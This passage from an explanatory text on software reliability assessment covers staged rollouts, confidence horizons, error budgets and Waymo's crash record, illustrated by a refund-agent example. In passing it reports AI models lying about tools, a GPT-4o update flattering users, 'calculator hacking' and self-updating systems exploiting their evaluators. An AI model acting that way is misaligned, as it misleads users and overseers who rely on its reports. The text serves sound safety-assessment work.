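| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change in rate per mile | Approximate 95% range |
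|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's estimate of b was −0.021. If disengagements were independent, the standard error would be 0.011, and the estimate would be weak evidence of improvement. Independent events produce monthly counts whose variance about equals their mean, but Waymo's variance was twice the mean, as it would be if disengagements came in clusters. Allowing for the extra variation raises the standard error to 0.016, which makes the trend indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

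Over two years, the range runs from a 72% fall in the disengagement rate to a 28% rise, so Waymo's cars may still have been improving. Waymo also had the lowest rate of the four, and diminishing returns would make further progress slow and hard to detect.

Cruise and Pony AI did have a measurable decline, but the analysis can't show that repairs caused it. It combines all of a company's cars, so easier routes or a different mix of vehicles could have contributed.

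### Repairs that make a system less safe

Most growth models assume that every repair succeeds, or smooth out the effects of repairs that fail. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They think the only way to become confident that a repair added no fault is to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from the repair.

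Even a successful improvement to one component can make the whole system worse. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions as training went on. A separate monitor, which sensed obstacles by laser, could brake to prevent a crash. They tested every version on 2,400 simulated trips, with and without the monitor. The crash rate with the monitor is

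crash rate = crash rate without the monitor × (1 − share of crashes it prevents)

With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the second version crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor. The monitor prevented 75% of those crashes, leaving 0.17 per kilometre. The fifth version crashed 26% less often without the monitor, at 0.51 times per kilometre, but the monitor prevented only 60% of those crashes. That left 0.20 per kilometre, 18% more than with the second version. Further training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent.

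Someone who assumed that the monitor would work as well with the fifth version as it had with the second would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions. Terrosi and colleagues used a very immature car, so their experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. The shop could have the same problem if a new model made fewer mistakes but more plausible ones, which employees would be less likely to catch. So the shop needs to test the agent and its safeguards together after each model change.

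Some AI systems now change themselves by turning experience into lasting updates. Pan and colleagues propose treating each update as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after. They warn that an update can damage earlier abilities, and that a higher score may only mean the system has learned to exploit its evaluator. They recommend that a person confirm any consequential change.

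### How much evidence survives a change

If every repair invalidated a system's earlier record, a developer that made frequent repairs would never accumulate much evidence of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to this position, accepting past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this may be too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. Small changes can still do so, however, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that a self-driving car's record may stop predicting its safety after any software update or expansion into a new area.

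Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can conclude from confidence c that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version's chance of failure per task is known to be p, the worst case for the new one is

chance of failure = c × p + (1 − c) × 1

The last term is there because the assessor hasn't ruled out a new version that always fails. With 90% confidence and an old rate of one in 1,000, the worst case is about 10%. A short run of successful tests lowers the worst case sharply. In a similar example, where the assessor is 99% sure the old rate was below one in 1,000, it falls from 11% to 0.5% after ten successful tests, and to about 0.1% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, however many more tests succeed.

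Littlewood and colleagues show that treating the new version as exactly as reliable as the old one, and so reusing the assessor's beliefs about the old failure rate, can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, after 10,000 successful tests, the reused beliefs give a failure rate of 0.8 in 10,000, while the worst case is 1.4 in 10,000. This can happen because the new version may be better than a terrible old one and still be mediocre, and a mediocre system is more likely than a terrible one to pass the tests.

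Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, get more from the old record by starting from a stronger belief. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new version is no worse *whatever the old version's true failure rate*. Let p now be the highest acceptable rate, and ε a stricter target that the assessor has some prior confidence both versions meet. After a very long failure-free record from the old version and n failure-free tasks from the new one, the assessor's confidence that the new version meets p is at least

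φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

Before the new version has handled any tasks, n is zero and the formula gives φ. If the assessor is 90% sure that a change did no harm, the old version's record can't guarantee more than 90% confidence in the new version, even if that record covers a billion tasks.

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its agent pays strangers less than once in 1,000 requests, and starts with 70% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. Using only the new version's record, it needs about 2,330 requests without such a payment. With a very long clean record from the old version and 90% confidence in the change, it needs about 830. At 95% confidence in the change, it needs none, so the shop must have a good argument for that confidence.

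### Whether a new AI model qualifies

Adding a safety check best fits the stronger belief. If the payment tool rejects some payments and changes nothing else, the new version can make a wrong payment only where the old one would have made it too. Salako and colleagues also include repairing a known defect in an otherwise identical system. A check or a repair can itself contain a mistake, so the assessor should base φ on how often similar changes have done harm.

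A new AI model looks more like a replacement built by better methods. Experience may show that newer models are usually better, but this doesn't establish that a particular new model will be at least as good as an excellent old one. If an assessor relies only on the general pattern, a long good record for the old model eventually lowers confidence in the new one. In several examples with self-driving cars, confidence in the new version peaked when the old one had driven about 500 million miles without a death, then fell because the assessor had never ruled out that an extremely safe old car would have an inadequate successor.

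Evidence from live use is also a reason not to assume that a new model is at least as reliable as the old one. GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation less often than GPT-5.2, but it lied about tools three times as often. A developer would have to argue separately that each kind of failure had become less common, and few could do so for a model whose behaviour may have changed everywhere.

The method also assumes that tasks are independent, that each version's failure rate is constant and that the old record contains no failures. A repair usually follows a failure, so the last assumption is false for the problem that prompted the repair. Salako and colleagues note that developers of critical software usually fix such a failure and reassess the system from scratch. Even this can be too optimistic, they add, if the developers ignore what the fault revealed about their earlier assumptions.

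When the shop changes its model, the price cap still holds, but the shop has to measure again how often the agent fails and how many of those failures employees catch. It starts with replayed requests, then uses a small share of live ones.

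## Widening use as evidence accumulates

A staged rollout releases a system to a small share of users or tasks first and widens use when the system meets set conditions. If the shop sends 5% of its requests to the new refund agent, and a fault makes that agent mishandle 20% of them, only 1% of all requests go wrong. These figures come from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services. Google advises measuring each version separately, because a 20% error rate in the new version is easy to spot, but the resulting 1% across the whole service can look like ordinary noise.

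A small first stage helps most when people are slow to react. Before an operator withdraws a faulty version, the number of failures is roughly

failures = failure rate × (tasks needed to detect the fault + tasks handled while people react)

Detecting a fault in a new version takes about the same number of tasks whatever its share of traffic, but the number of tasks it handles while the operator reacts grows with that share. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and a new version fails in one conversation in 1,000. The operator needs 20,000 conversations with the new version to detect the fault, then a day to confirm it and withdraw the version. During that day, the version would fail in about 100 conversations if it handled 1% of traffic and about 10,000 if it handled all of it.

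| Share of traffic | Time until withdrawal | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day | 10,020 |
| 1% | 1.2 days | 120 |
| 0.01% | 21 days | 21 |

Starting with 1% of traffic instead of all of it avoids 9,900 failures and takes about five hours longer. Lowering the starting share to 0.01% avoids only 99 more failures and adds almost three weeks.

### What a stage needs

Before each stage begins, the operator should write down its size, its duration, and the conditions for passing and for stopping. The shop might plan its first two stages like this.

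| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Use allowed | An employee approves every refund | The agent pays refunds under €50 itself |
| Size | 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests |
| Duration | 23 days, plus 30 for disputes | 68 days, plus 30 for disputes |
| Pass | At most four wrong decisions | At most eight wrong decisions |
| Stop | One attempt to pay a stranger | One attempt to pay a stranger |

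Four failures in 1,000 requests give a 95% upper bound of 0.92% on the failure rate, and eight in 3,000 give 0.48%. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance of passing the first stage. But an agent that fails 0.3% of the time has an 18% chance of not passing, so a narrow miss doesn't prove the agent is bad. The shop should decide in advance whether to allow a second attempt, because extending the stage until the agent passes would give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

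Each stage has to last long enough for the slowest important sign of trouble to appear. OpenAI took about a day to roll out a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but about three days to recognise the problem, so everyone already had the update by then. Google says a stage should also include busy periods, since some faults appear only under heavy load. The period each measurement covers also has to fit the length of the stage. An "errors in the past hour" figure can make a 30-minute trial look bad because it includes errors from before the trial.

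An operator can choose the size of a stage based on the harm it is willing to risk. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a method for making the next stage as large as possible while keeping the chance of a chosen loss, such as losing trips from more than 1,000 users, below a set limit. Suppose the shop thinks its new agent could fail up to 2% of the time and wants a 95% chance of no more than five wrong refunds. The expected number of wrong refunds must then stay below about 2.6, which allows 130 requests.

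130 requests without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 2.3%, which is no better than what the shop already believed. The shop could gather more evidence without more harm by having employees approve each refund. It could also send the new agent copies of live requests and discard its answers, as long as the agent has no access to real payments. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) sets one harm limit for the whole rollout and lets the operator reserve part of it for later stages, which is useful if developers expect to change the product during the rollout.

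A company can also expand an agent's permissions in stages. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google does this with an AI agent that responds to outages in its live systems. At first, a person must approve each fix. The agent may later act alone, but only on specific, well-defined problems and only after it has shown a sustained and statistically significant success rate on cases that experts have checked. A separate control system sends a decision back to a person when the risk looks high, and engineers can pause all agents at once. The agent has handled thousands of incidents, but *AI in SRE* doesn't report how often it was right, so outsiders can't judge whether the conditions for acting alone are strict enough.

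They also point out that stopping is harder when a service changes quickly. If developers have released dozens of other changes since the faulty one, returning to the old version may remove a security fix. They recommend building switches that turn off one feature at a time.

### The confidence horizon

Passing a stage shows how a system performed at that scale, but the operator needs to predict how it will perform at the next. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate the confidence horizon, which is how much more a system can be used before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. They developed the method for self-driving vehicles, but it also suits the shop's identity check, because the check may be simple enough to have no dangerous faults.

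Let P be the assessor's confidence, before the check goes live, that it has no fault that would let the agent pay a stranger. If there is such a fault, let q be the chance that it causes a wrong payment on any one request. A faulty check then gets through T requests without a mishap with probability (1 − q)^T. By Bayes' theorem, after T clean requests, the chance that the next F are also clean is

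[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

Because q is unknown, the method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, uses the value of q that makes this chance smallest. That value lies between the extremes, because a fault with a large q would probably have shown itself already, and one with a tiny q would probably do no harm in the next F requests. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that spreading the assessor's doubt over several values of q never gives a lower result.

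Let k be F/T, the ratio of future to past use, and let x be (1 − q)^T, the chance that a faulty check would have survived so far. The formula becomes

[P + (1 − P)x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero shows that the smallest chance of no mishap is (k + 1)x^k. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, x is 0.69 and that chance is 0.94.

After 4,000 clean requests, the shop can therefore be at least 94% confident that the next 20,000 will be clean. The 94% figure assumes the worst case, in which the fault causes a payment to a stranger about once in 10,800 requests. At that rate, the fault has a 69% chance of not appearing in the first 4,000 requests and an 84% chance of appearing in the next 20,000.

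Most of the 94% comes from the starting belief. A check without a fault never fails, so the chance of no mishap is at least P, and the shop could have claimed 90% before it had any record. An assessor without prior knowledge would give even the next 4,000 requests only a 50% chance of passing without a mishap, whereas starting from P = 0.9 gives 97%.

The worst case matters just as much. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against treating every value of q as equally likely. This assumption looks cautious because it implies that a faulty check fails half the time on average, but a check that bad would fail almost at once, so even a short clean record practically rules it out. In the shop's example, the assumption would lower the estimated chance of a mishap in the next 20,000 requests from 6% to about one in 43,000.

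Bishop and colleagues calculate the P that an assessor needs for different horizons. These are some of their results.

| Future use ÷ past use (k) | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% confidence | P for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

To be 95% confident of as much failure-free use again as the system has already had, an assessor has to start with 82% confidence. To be 95% confident of ten times as much, the assessor has to start with 93%, so the record adds only two percentage points.

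### How growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing service reaches it sooner. If use is constant, k = 5 means that one clean year supports confidence in the next five. If use grows linearly from zero, total use is proportional to the square of the time elapsed. After a clean period t, the horizon h in calendar time satisfies

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

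With k = 5, the horizon h still grows in proportion to the length of the clean record t (h = 1.45t), so one clean year supports confidence in about the next 17 months.

Exponential growth, which Bishop and colleagues don't work through, gives a different result. If use doubles every d months, total use soon does too, and the horizon satisfies

2^(h/d) = k + 1

h = d × log₂(k + 1)

The elapsed time t has dropped out, so the horizon is the same however long the clean record is. With use doubling every three months and k = 5, it is 3 × 2.585, or about 7.8 months. The table compares the three cases for k = 5. The last column starts a little below 7.8 because its values are based on use since the launch of the service.

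| Clean record | Horizon, constant use | Horizon, linear growth | Horizon, doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 17 months | 7.5 months |
| 2 years | 10 years | 35 months | 7.7 months |
| 4 years | 20 years | 70 months | 7.8 months |

When use grows exponentially, each doubling period contains about as much use as all earlier periods combined. The operator can lengthen the horizon by slowing growth or by finding a better reason for the starting belief. For a 12-month horizon at the same growth rate, k must be 15, and the P needed for 95% confidence rises from 0.92 to 0.94.

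A sudden expansion also shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a firm runs five driverless vehicles at a restricted site for two years without a mishap, then starts adding ten a month. With k = 5, the horizon would have been ten years with only the original five vehicles, but the expansion cuts it to ten months. If the firm instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The firm gets nearly as many vehicles in the long run and has more time to respond if its confidence proves misplaced.

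### A service that replaces its model every few months

The calculation holds only between significant updates, a limit that Salako and Muhammad also set on their results for self-driving cars. An operator that replaces its model every three months can still apply the calculation to the current version. If use is constant and the first month passes without a failure, the remaining two months correspond to k = 2, for which 95% confidence requires a P of 0.88.

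That 95% doesn't cover the first month, when the model has no record. Over its whole three months, a model with P = 0.88 has up to a 12% chance of a mishap. If the operator releases four such models in a year and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one mishap could reach 40%. To do better, the operator has to argue that each change did no harm, so that part of the old record still counts.

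Evidence from early use also carries over to wider use only if the system is used in the same way. Bishop and colleagues warn that a single test car can't sample every region where a fleet will drive. Widening the use of an AI service can itself change the requests it receives. The shop's employees are a safe first group, but they won't write like customers or try to cheat. A random share of customers gives better evidence about other customers, though at greater risk. Even a random share may not show what fraudsters will do once the agent handles enough money to be worth attacking.

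An assessor can sometimes reuse a system's record from other conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from conditions where 14% of scenarios are adverse to conditions where 9% are. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the car is 84% without any earlier record and about 90% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions. A longer old record adds very little, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence. The operator of a chatbot would also have to show that its new users were no harder to serve than the old ones, which it often can't know in advance.

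Mishaps also have to be noticeable. If the operator notices only one in ten, a horizon of five times the past use shrinks to half the past use. If customers take a month to dispute a payment, the latest month isn't yet part of the clean record. With use doubling every three months, that delay shortens the horizon from 7.8 months to 6.8.

The starting belief is the hardest assumption to defend. Bishop and colleagues point out that expensive, careful projects produced early Space Shuttle software with a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and a first Ariane 5 control system that was certain to destroy the rocket. They think a substantial P is plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places, which might include the shop's identity check, but not generally for complex systems that rely on machine learning.

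For complex systems, they suggest replacing "no fault" with "a failure rate too low to matter over the period in question". In their example, a decision-maker is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. At that rate, test cars driving 10,000 kilometres a month could run for 100 vehicle-months before the added risk of an accident reached one percentage point. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would need a failure rate below one in a billion conversations to keep the added risk below one percentage point for a single day, and nobody has good grounds for believing that a language model is that reliable.

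A single mishap also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault, and in the worst case, a system with a fault fails often. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after such a failure, investigate it and start a new assessment. But it makes the confidence horizon useful only for failures that should never happen, so operators need another method for the ordinary mistakes that every AI service makes.

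### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the approach Google developed for running large online services, deals with ordinary failures by setting an error budget. A team chooses a target for the share of requests that should succeed, and the budget is whatever remains:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of tasks

A 99.9% target allows an error budget of 1,000 failures per million tasks. Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks stops all releases, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the service meets its target again. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to investigate the cause and commit to fixing it. Stopping releases makes sense because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of the outages at Google.

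The budget can also be used to estimate the benefit of a staged rollout. Suppose a service handles a million requests in four weeks, and a new version fails on 20% of them. The new version would use up the budget of 1,000 failures in about three and a half hours if it were released to everyone, but would take almost three days if it were released to 5% of traffic.

Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the error budget settles a conflict between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Both groups agree on the target in advance, and neither group does the measuring. While some of the budget remains, developers can take risks, and when it is nearly gone, they have a reason of their own to test more. This works only if someone has the authority to stop a launch. However, Google Cloud (2018) warns that unreleased changes pile up during a long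 freeze and that many of them break when releases resume.

Google's monitoring can count failed requests automatically, but an AI agent may answer promptly and still pay the wrong amount, so the operator has to estimate the number of failures from graded cases. If it grades a random 10,000 of a million tasks and finds ten failures, the best estimate is 1,000 failures in total, which is exactly the budget. The true number could be anywhere from about 480 to 1,840, so the operator can't tell whether about half the budget is left or failures have exceeded it by 84%.

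Operators of small services have the opposite problem of knowing how many failures occurred but learning little from the count. With a 99.9% target and about 1,330 requests a month, the refund shop's monthly budget would allow only one failure. An agent that failed half as often as the target allows would still exceed that budget about one month in seven. For ordinary mistakes, the shop would do better to use a longer period or a lower target.

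Trivial and severe failures need separate budgets. Google compares two faults in a contacts app. One sometimes prevents profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Both could produce the same number of errors, but Google would take the whole service down to deal with the second. If the shop allowed 40 failures of any kind in 4,000 requests, its agent could pay ten strangers and still be allowed 30 more failures.

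Giving severe failures more weight doesn't fully solve this, because a month with few minor errors would still leave room in the budget for a payment to a stranger. Google's general argument for spending the budget doesn't apply to severe failures either. Google says a service shouldn't exceed its target by much, since extra reliability slows development and people whose phones work 99% of the time won't notice the difference, but a customer will notice if their refund goes to somebody else. The shop therefore needs a separate budget for each level of severity. The budget for payments to strangers should be zero, and the shop should count the attempts that its identity check blocks, so that it has a warning before one succeeds.

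## Learning in deployment or waiting for assurance

Staged rollouts and error budgets limit the harm a system does while its operator learns about it, but they don't settle whether to release a system that nobody can prove safe. Supporters of early release argue that some failures appear only in real use, that developers learn a lot from small early failures that do tolerable harm, that delaying release also harms people, and that developers will learn what they need to before failures become serious. Whether each premise is true can vary from system to system.

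### The case for early release

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) explains why tests before release can't find every hazard. It imagines a developer that records 100 million miles of road data, uses them to simulate 10 billion miles, and then completes 10 million test miles without an incident. Suppose there are 50 rare hazards on the roads, and a car meets each one about once in 100 million miles. Each hazard has a 37% chance of never appearing in the road data, so about 18 will be missing. A car will meet one of those 18 about once every 5.4 million miles, a distance a large fleet covers in a week or two.

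Some failures also depend on how people respond to a product. Fraudsters won't study a refund agent until it can pay them, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. But the claim that a failure could only have been found in use is sometimes an excuse. OpenAI later found that replaying old conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before it released GPT-5.1. Developers should try such methods before experimenting on the public.

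OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. In 2025 it argued that advanced AI will arrive through a series of increasingly capable systems, and that developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. This works only if the next system fails in roughly the same ways as the current one.

Studying small failures helps prevent large ones only if they share causes. If the refund agent overpays by €5 because it misreads prices, fixing that fault may also prevent an overpayment of €5,000. But the shop can't find out whether its identity check works by studying small overpayments, however many there are.

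The harm from delay depends on what the new system would replace. Waiting an extra day for a refund does a customer little harm, but the case against delay is much stronger when a system could prevent road deaths. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

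### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many American lives would be lost by delaying autonomous vehicles. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their model, which covers 500 possible futures. These differ in how quickly people adopt the cars and the cars improve, how much people travel, and whether ordinary cars also become safer.

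RAND describes two of these futures in detail. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and 40 years after their introduction they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040, account for 80% of miles within 30 years, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

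Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than stricter policies did in the long term in all 500 modeled futures, and in the near term in most of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release could save thousands more lives in the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30 years.

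At its simplest, the calculation is

lives saved in a year = deaths without self-driving cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars drove 2% of all miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 74 lives a year. At 80% of miles and 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes later, when the cars are safer and more widely used, and the early cars matter mainly because they help us reach that point sooner.

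A much simpler version of RAND's model can show which assumptions matter most. It keeps annual deaths without self-driving cars at 37,000 and lets both use and safety rise linearly. Its totals for the two futures are lower than RAND's, partly because travel grows in RAND's model, but the ratio between the two totals is almost the same. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| What happens | Lives saved by 2070 |
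|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 777,000 |
| The same, but two years later | 724,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Release in 2020, withdrawal in 2025, return in 2045 at 90% safer | 280,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no further improvement | 89,000 |

A two-year delay in releasing self-driving cars results in 53,000 more deaths, because the lost two years come at the end of the period, when the cars would be safest. This supports the premise that delay harms people. But early release does worse than waiting if the cars stop improving, or if a bad crash turns the public against them for 20 years. Kalra thinks such a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right time to release is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

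Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of a company developing self-driving vehicles when RAND published the study. RAND discloses this and says neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.

### Releasing a car without knowing how safe it is

The model starts with a car that is 10% safer than a human driver, but RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that level. This is Koopman and Wagner's main objection. Kalra and Groves treated safety at release as known and explored uncertainty about how it would improve later, but a real developer doesn't know how safe its car is at release.

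In the simple model, misjudging how safe the cars are at release does little harm by itself. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers in 2020 but still became 90% safer by 2035, they would cause about 28 extra deaths before they became as safe as human drivers. If they started out twice as dangerous, they would cause about 7,700, and early release would still save far more lives than waiting until 2040. The early deaths are few because there are few cars at first. However, cars that turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers probably wouldn't stay on the road long enough to improve, so the error would do most of its harm through the backlash.

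Koopman and Wagner accept that developers will have to release cars before they can be sure of their safety. They suggest replacing proof on the first day with what they call positive trust balance, which has four parts:

- as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable
- rigorous engineering, including established standards for conventional software
- feedback from live use, with a response to every incident and near miss
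- a safety culture strong enough to act on bad news

Suppose a developer estimates that its car is 20% safer than a human driver, but the plausible range runs from 60% safer to 60% more dangerous. A traditional safety engineer would keep the car off the road until the range had narrowed. Koopman and Wagner would allow release if the expected result was acceptable and the developer firmly committed to narrowing the range quickly. Near misses help with this because engineers can find and remove their causes before many people get hurt.

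This permission is easy to abuse. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that developers can set a low standard at release because later updates will fix the bugs. They also say that no developer should release a car it suspects is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting. But their approach doesn't specify how wide the range may be, and a safety culture is difficult for outsiders to inspect.

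Better tests could narrow the range before release. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that an independent body test each car in two ways. The first test, much like a driving exam, checks basic competence in known situations. The second is a simulation that estimates the crash rate by making dangerous encounters more common than on real roads, then correcting for the difference. For example, if the simulator makes dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times more frequent, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This greatly reduces the number of miles needed, but the estimate is reliable only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

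### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's driving record is the best available test of the case for deployment. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The table compares their crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
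| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

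The company gets data on its own crashes from federally required reports and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It weights the human drivers' figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city streets have more crashes. It also raises their injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it.

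Other limits are harder to correct. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also combines many versions of the software, so the total could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of serious injuries could be slightly too low. The benefit also varies by type of crash, with a rate of injury crashes 96% lower than human drivers' at intersections but only 48% lower for front-to-rear crashes.

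*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, reached a similar conclusion. Companies have to report trivial contacts that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes that involved a Waymo car without a human driver. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles gave the 68% lower crash rate that TechSpot reported.

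IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on at most seven crashes. In San Francisco, the researchers compared Waymo's cars, which mostly drove in the dense city, with human drivers across a wider region that includes Oakland. This probably made Waymo look worse there than it was.

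Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries. Teoh and colleagues regard this as a statistical bias but also as a possible real benefit, since fewer people are at risk. The benefit would shrink if empty robotaxis added enough traffic.

Critics dispute how much these comparisons prove. A reply on Koopman's newsletter calls Waymo's claims overstated, says they wouldn't apply to other companies even if true, and predicts that it will take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) also argues that nobody knows the answer yet. These objections are strongest for deaths, new cities and other companies. They are much weaker for injuries in the places where Waymo has driven most, because two different methods found large differences there.

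A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans instead compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs, although Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes the finding and points out that a single incident makes up a third of the evidence. With only about three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4, even if the rest of the comparison were perfect. But professional drivers may well be a harder standard to beat than the average driver, since the average includes people who drive drunk, and the comparison is worth repeating with better data.

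Crash rates also leave out some kinds of failure. Yarin and Anand (2026), who worked on safety at the ride-hail company Lyft, note in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger or bystander without the car hitting anything. A developer that wants to learn from such failures has to record them separately.

### What Waymo's expansion proves

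Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and limited service in Austin in 2024, and by early 2026 it was in ten American cities, according to Liu and colleagues. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024.

This history shows that a company can expand the use of an unproved AI system in steps and end up with far fewer injuries per mile than the drivers it replaces. It doesn't show that the slow expansion was the reason, because there is no otherwise identical company that expanded quickly to compare with Waymo. The company also spent 11 years on the technology before opening the service, so its record supports patience as well as learning in use. Before it releases each configuration, it prepares a safety case, which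 is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Waymo cites RAND's study against waiting for perfection, but its own process is much stricter than releasing a car and fixing whatever goes wrong.

Looking only at Waymo also introduces survivorship bias. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes later ended. Cruise had also failed to report its crash fully to the federal regulator, so a developer's promise to learn from live use gives little assurance unless someone can check what it reports.

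It is less certain that companies learn these lessons in time. Hawkins (2026) says in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that in some cases even a software fix didn't solve the problem. Outside researchers learn even more slowly. The IIHS study used crashes up to December 2024 and appeared in July 2026, by which time Waymo's cars had driven another 220 million miles, more than four times the distance the study covered. The institute's president says current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

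Driving is also unusually suited to learning in use. Crashes are visible, each one harms a limited number of people, and there are good records of what human drivers do. An operator of a chatbot that gives medical advice has none of these advantages.

### The case for waiting

People who want developers to wait for assurance point first to harms that can't be undone. A shop can recover from a wrong refund, but updating a car's software after a fatal crash doesn't help the pedestrian it killed. If a system could cause a catastrophe, there might be no chance to learn from its first serious failure and correct it.

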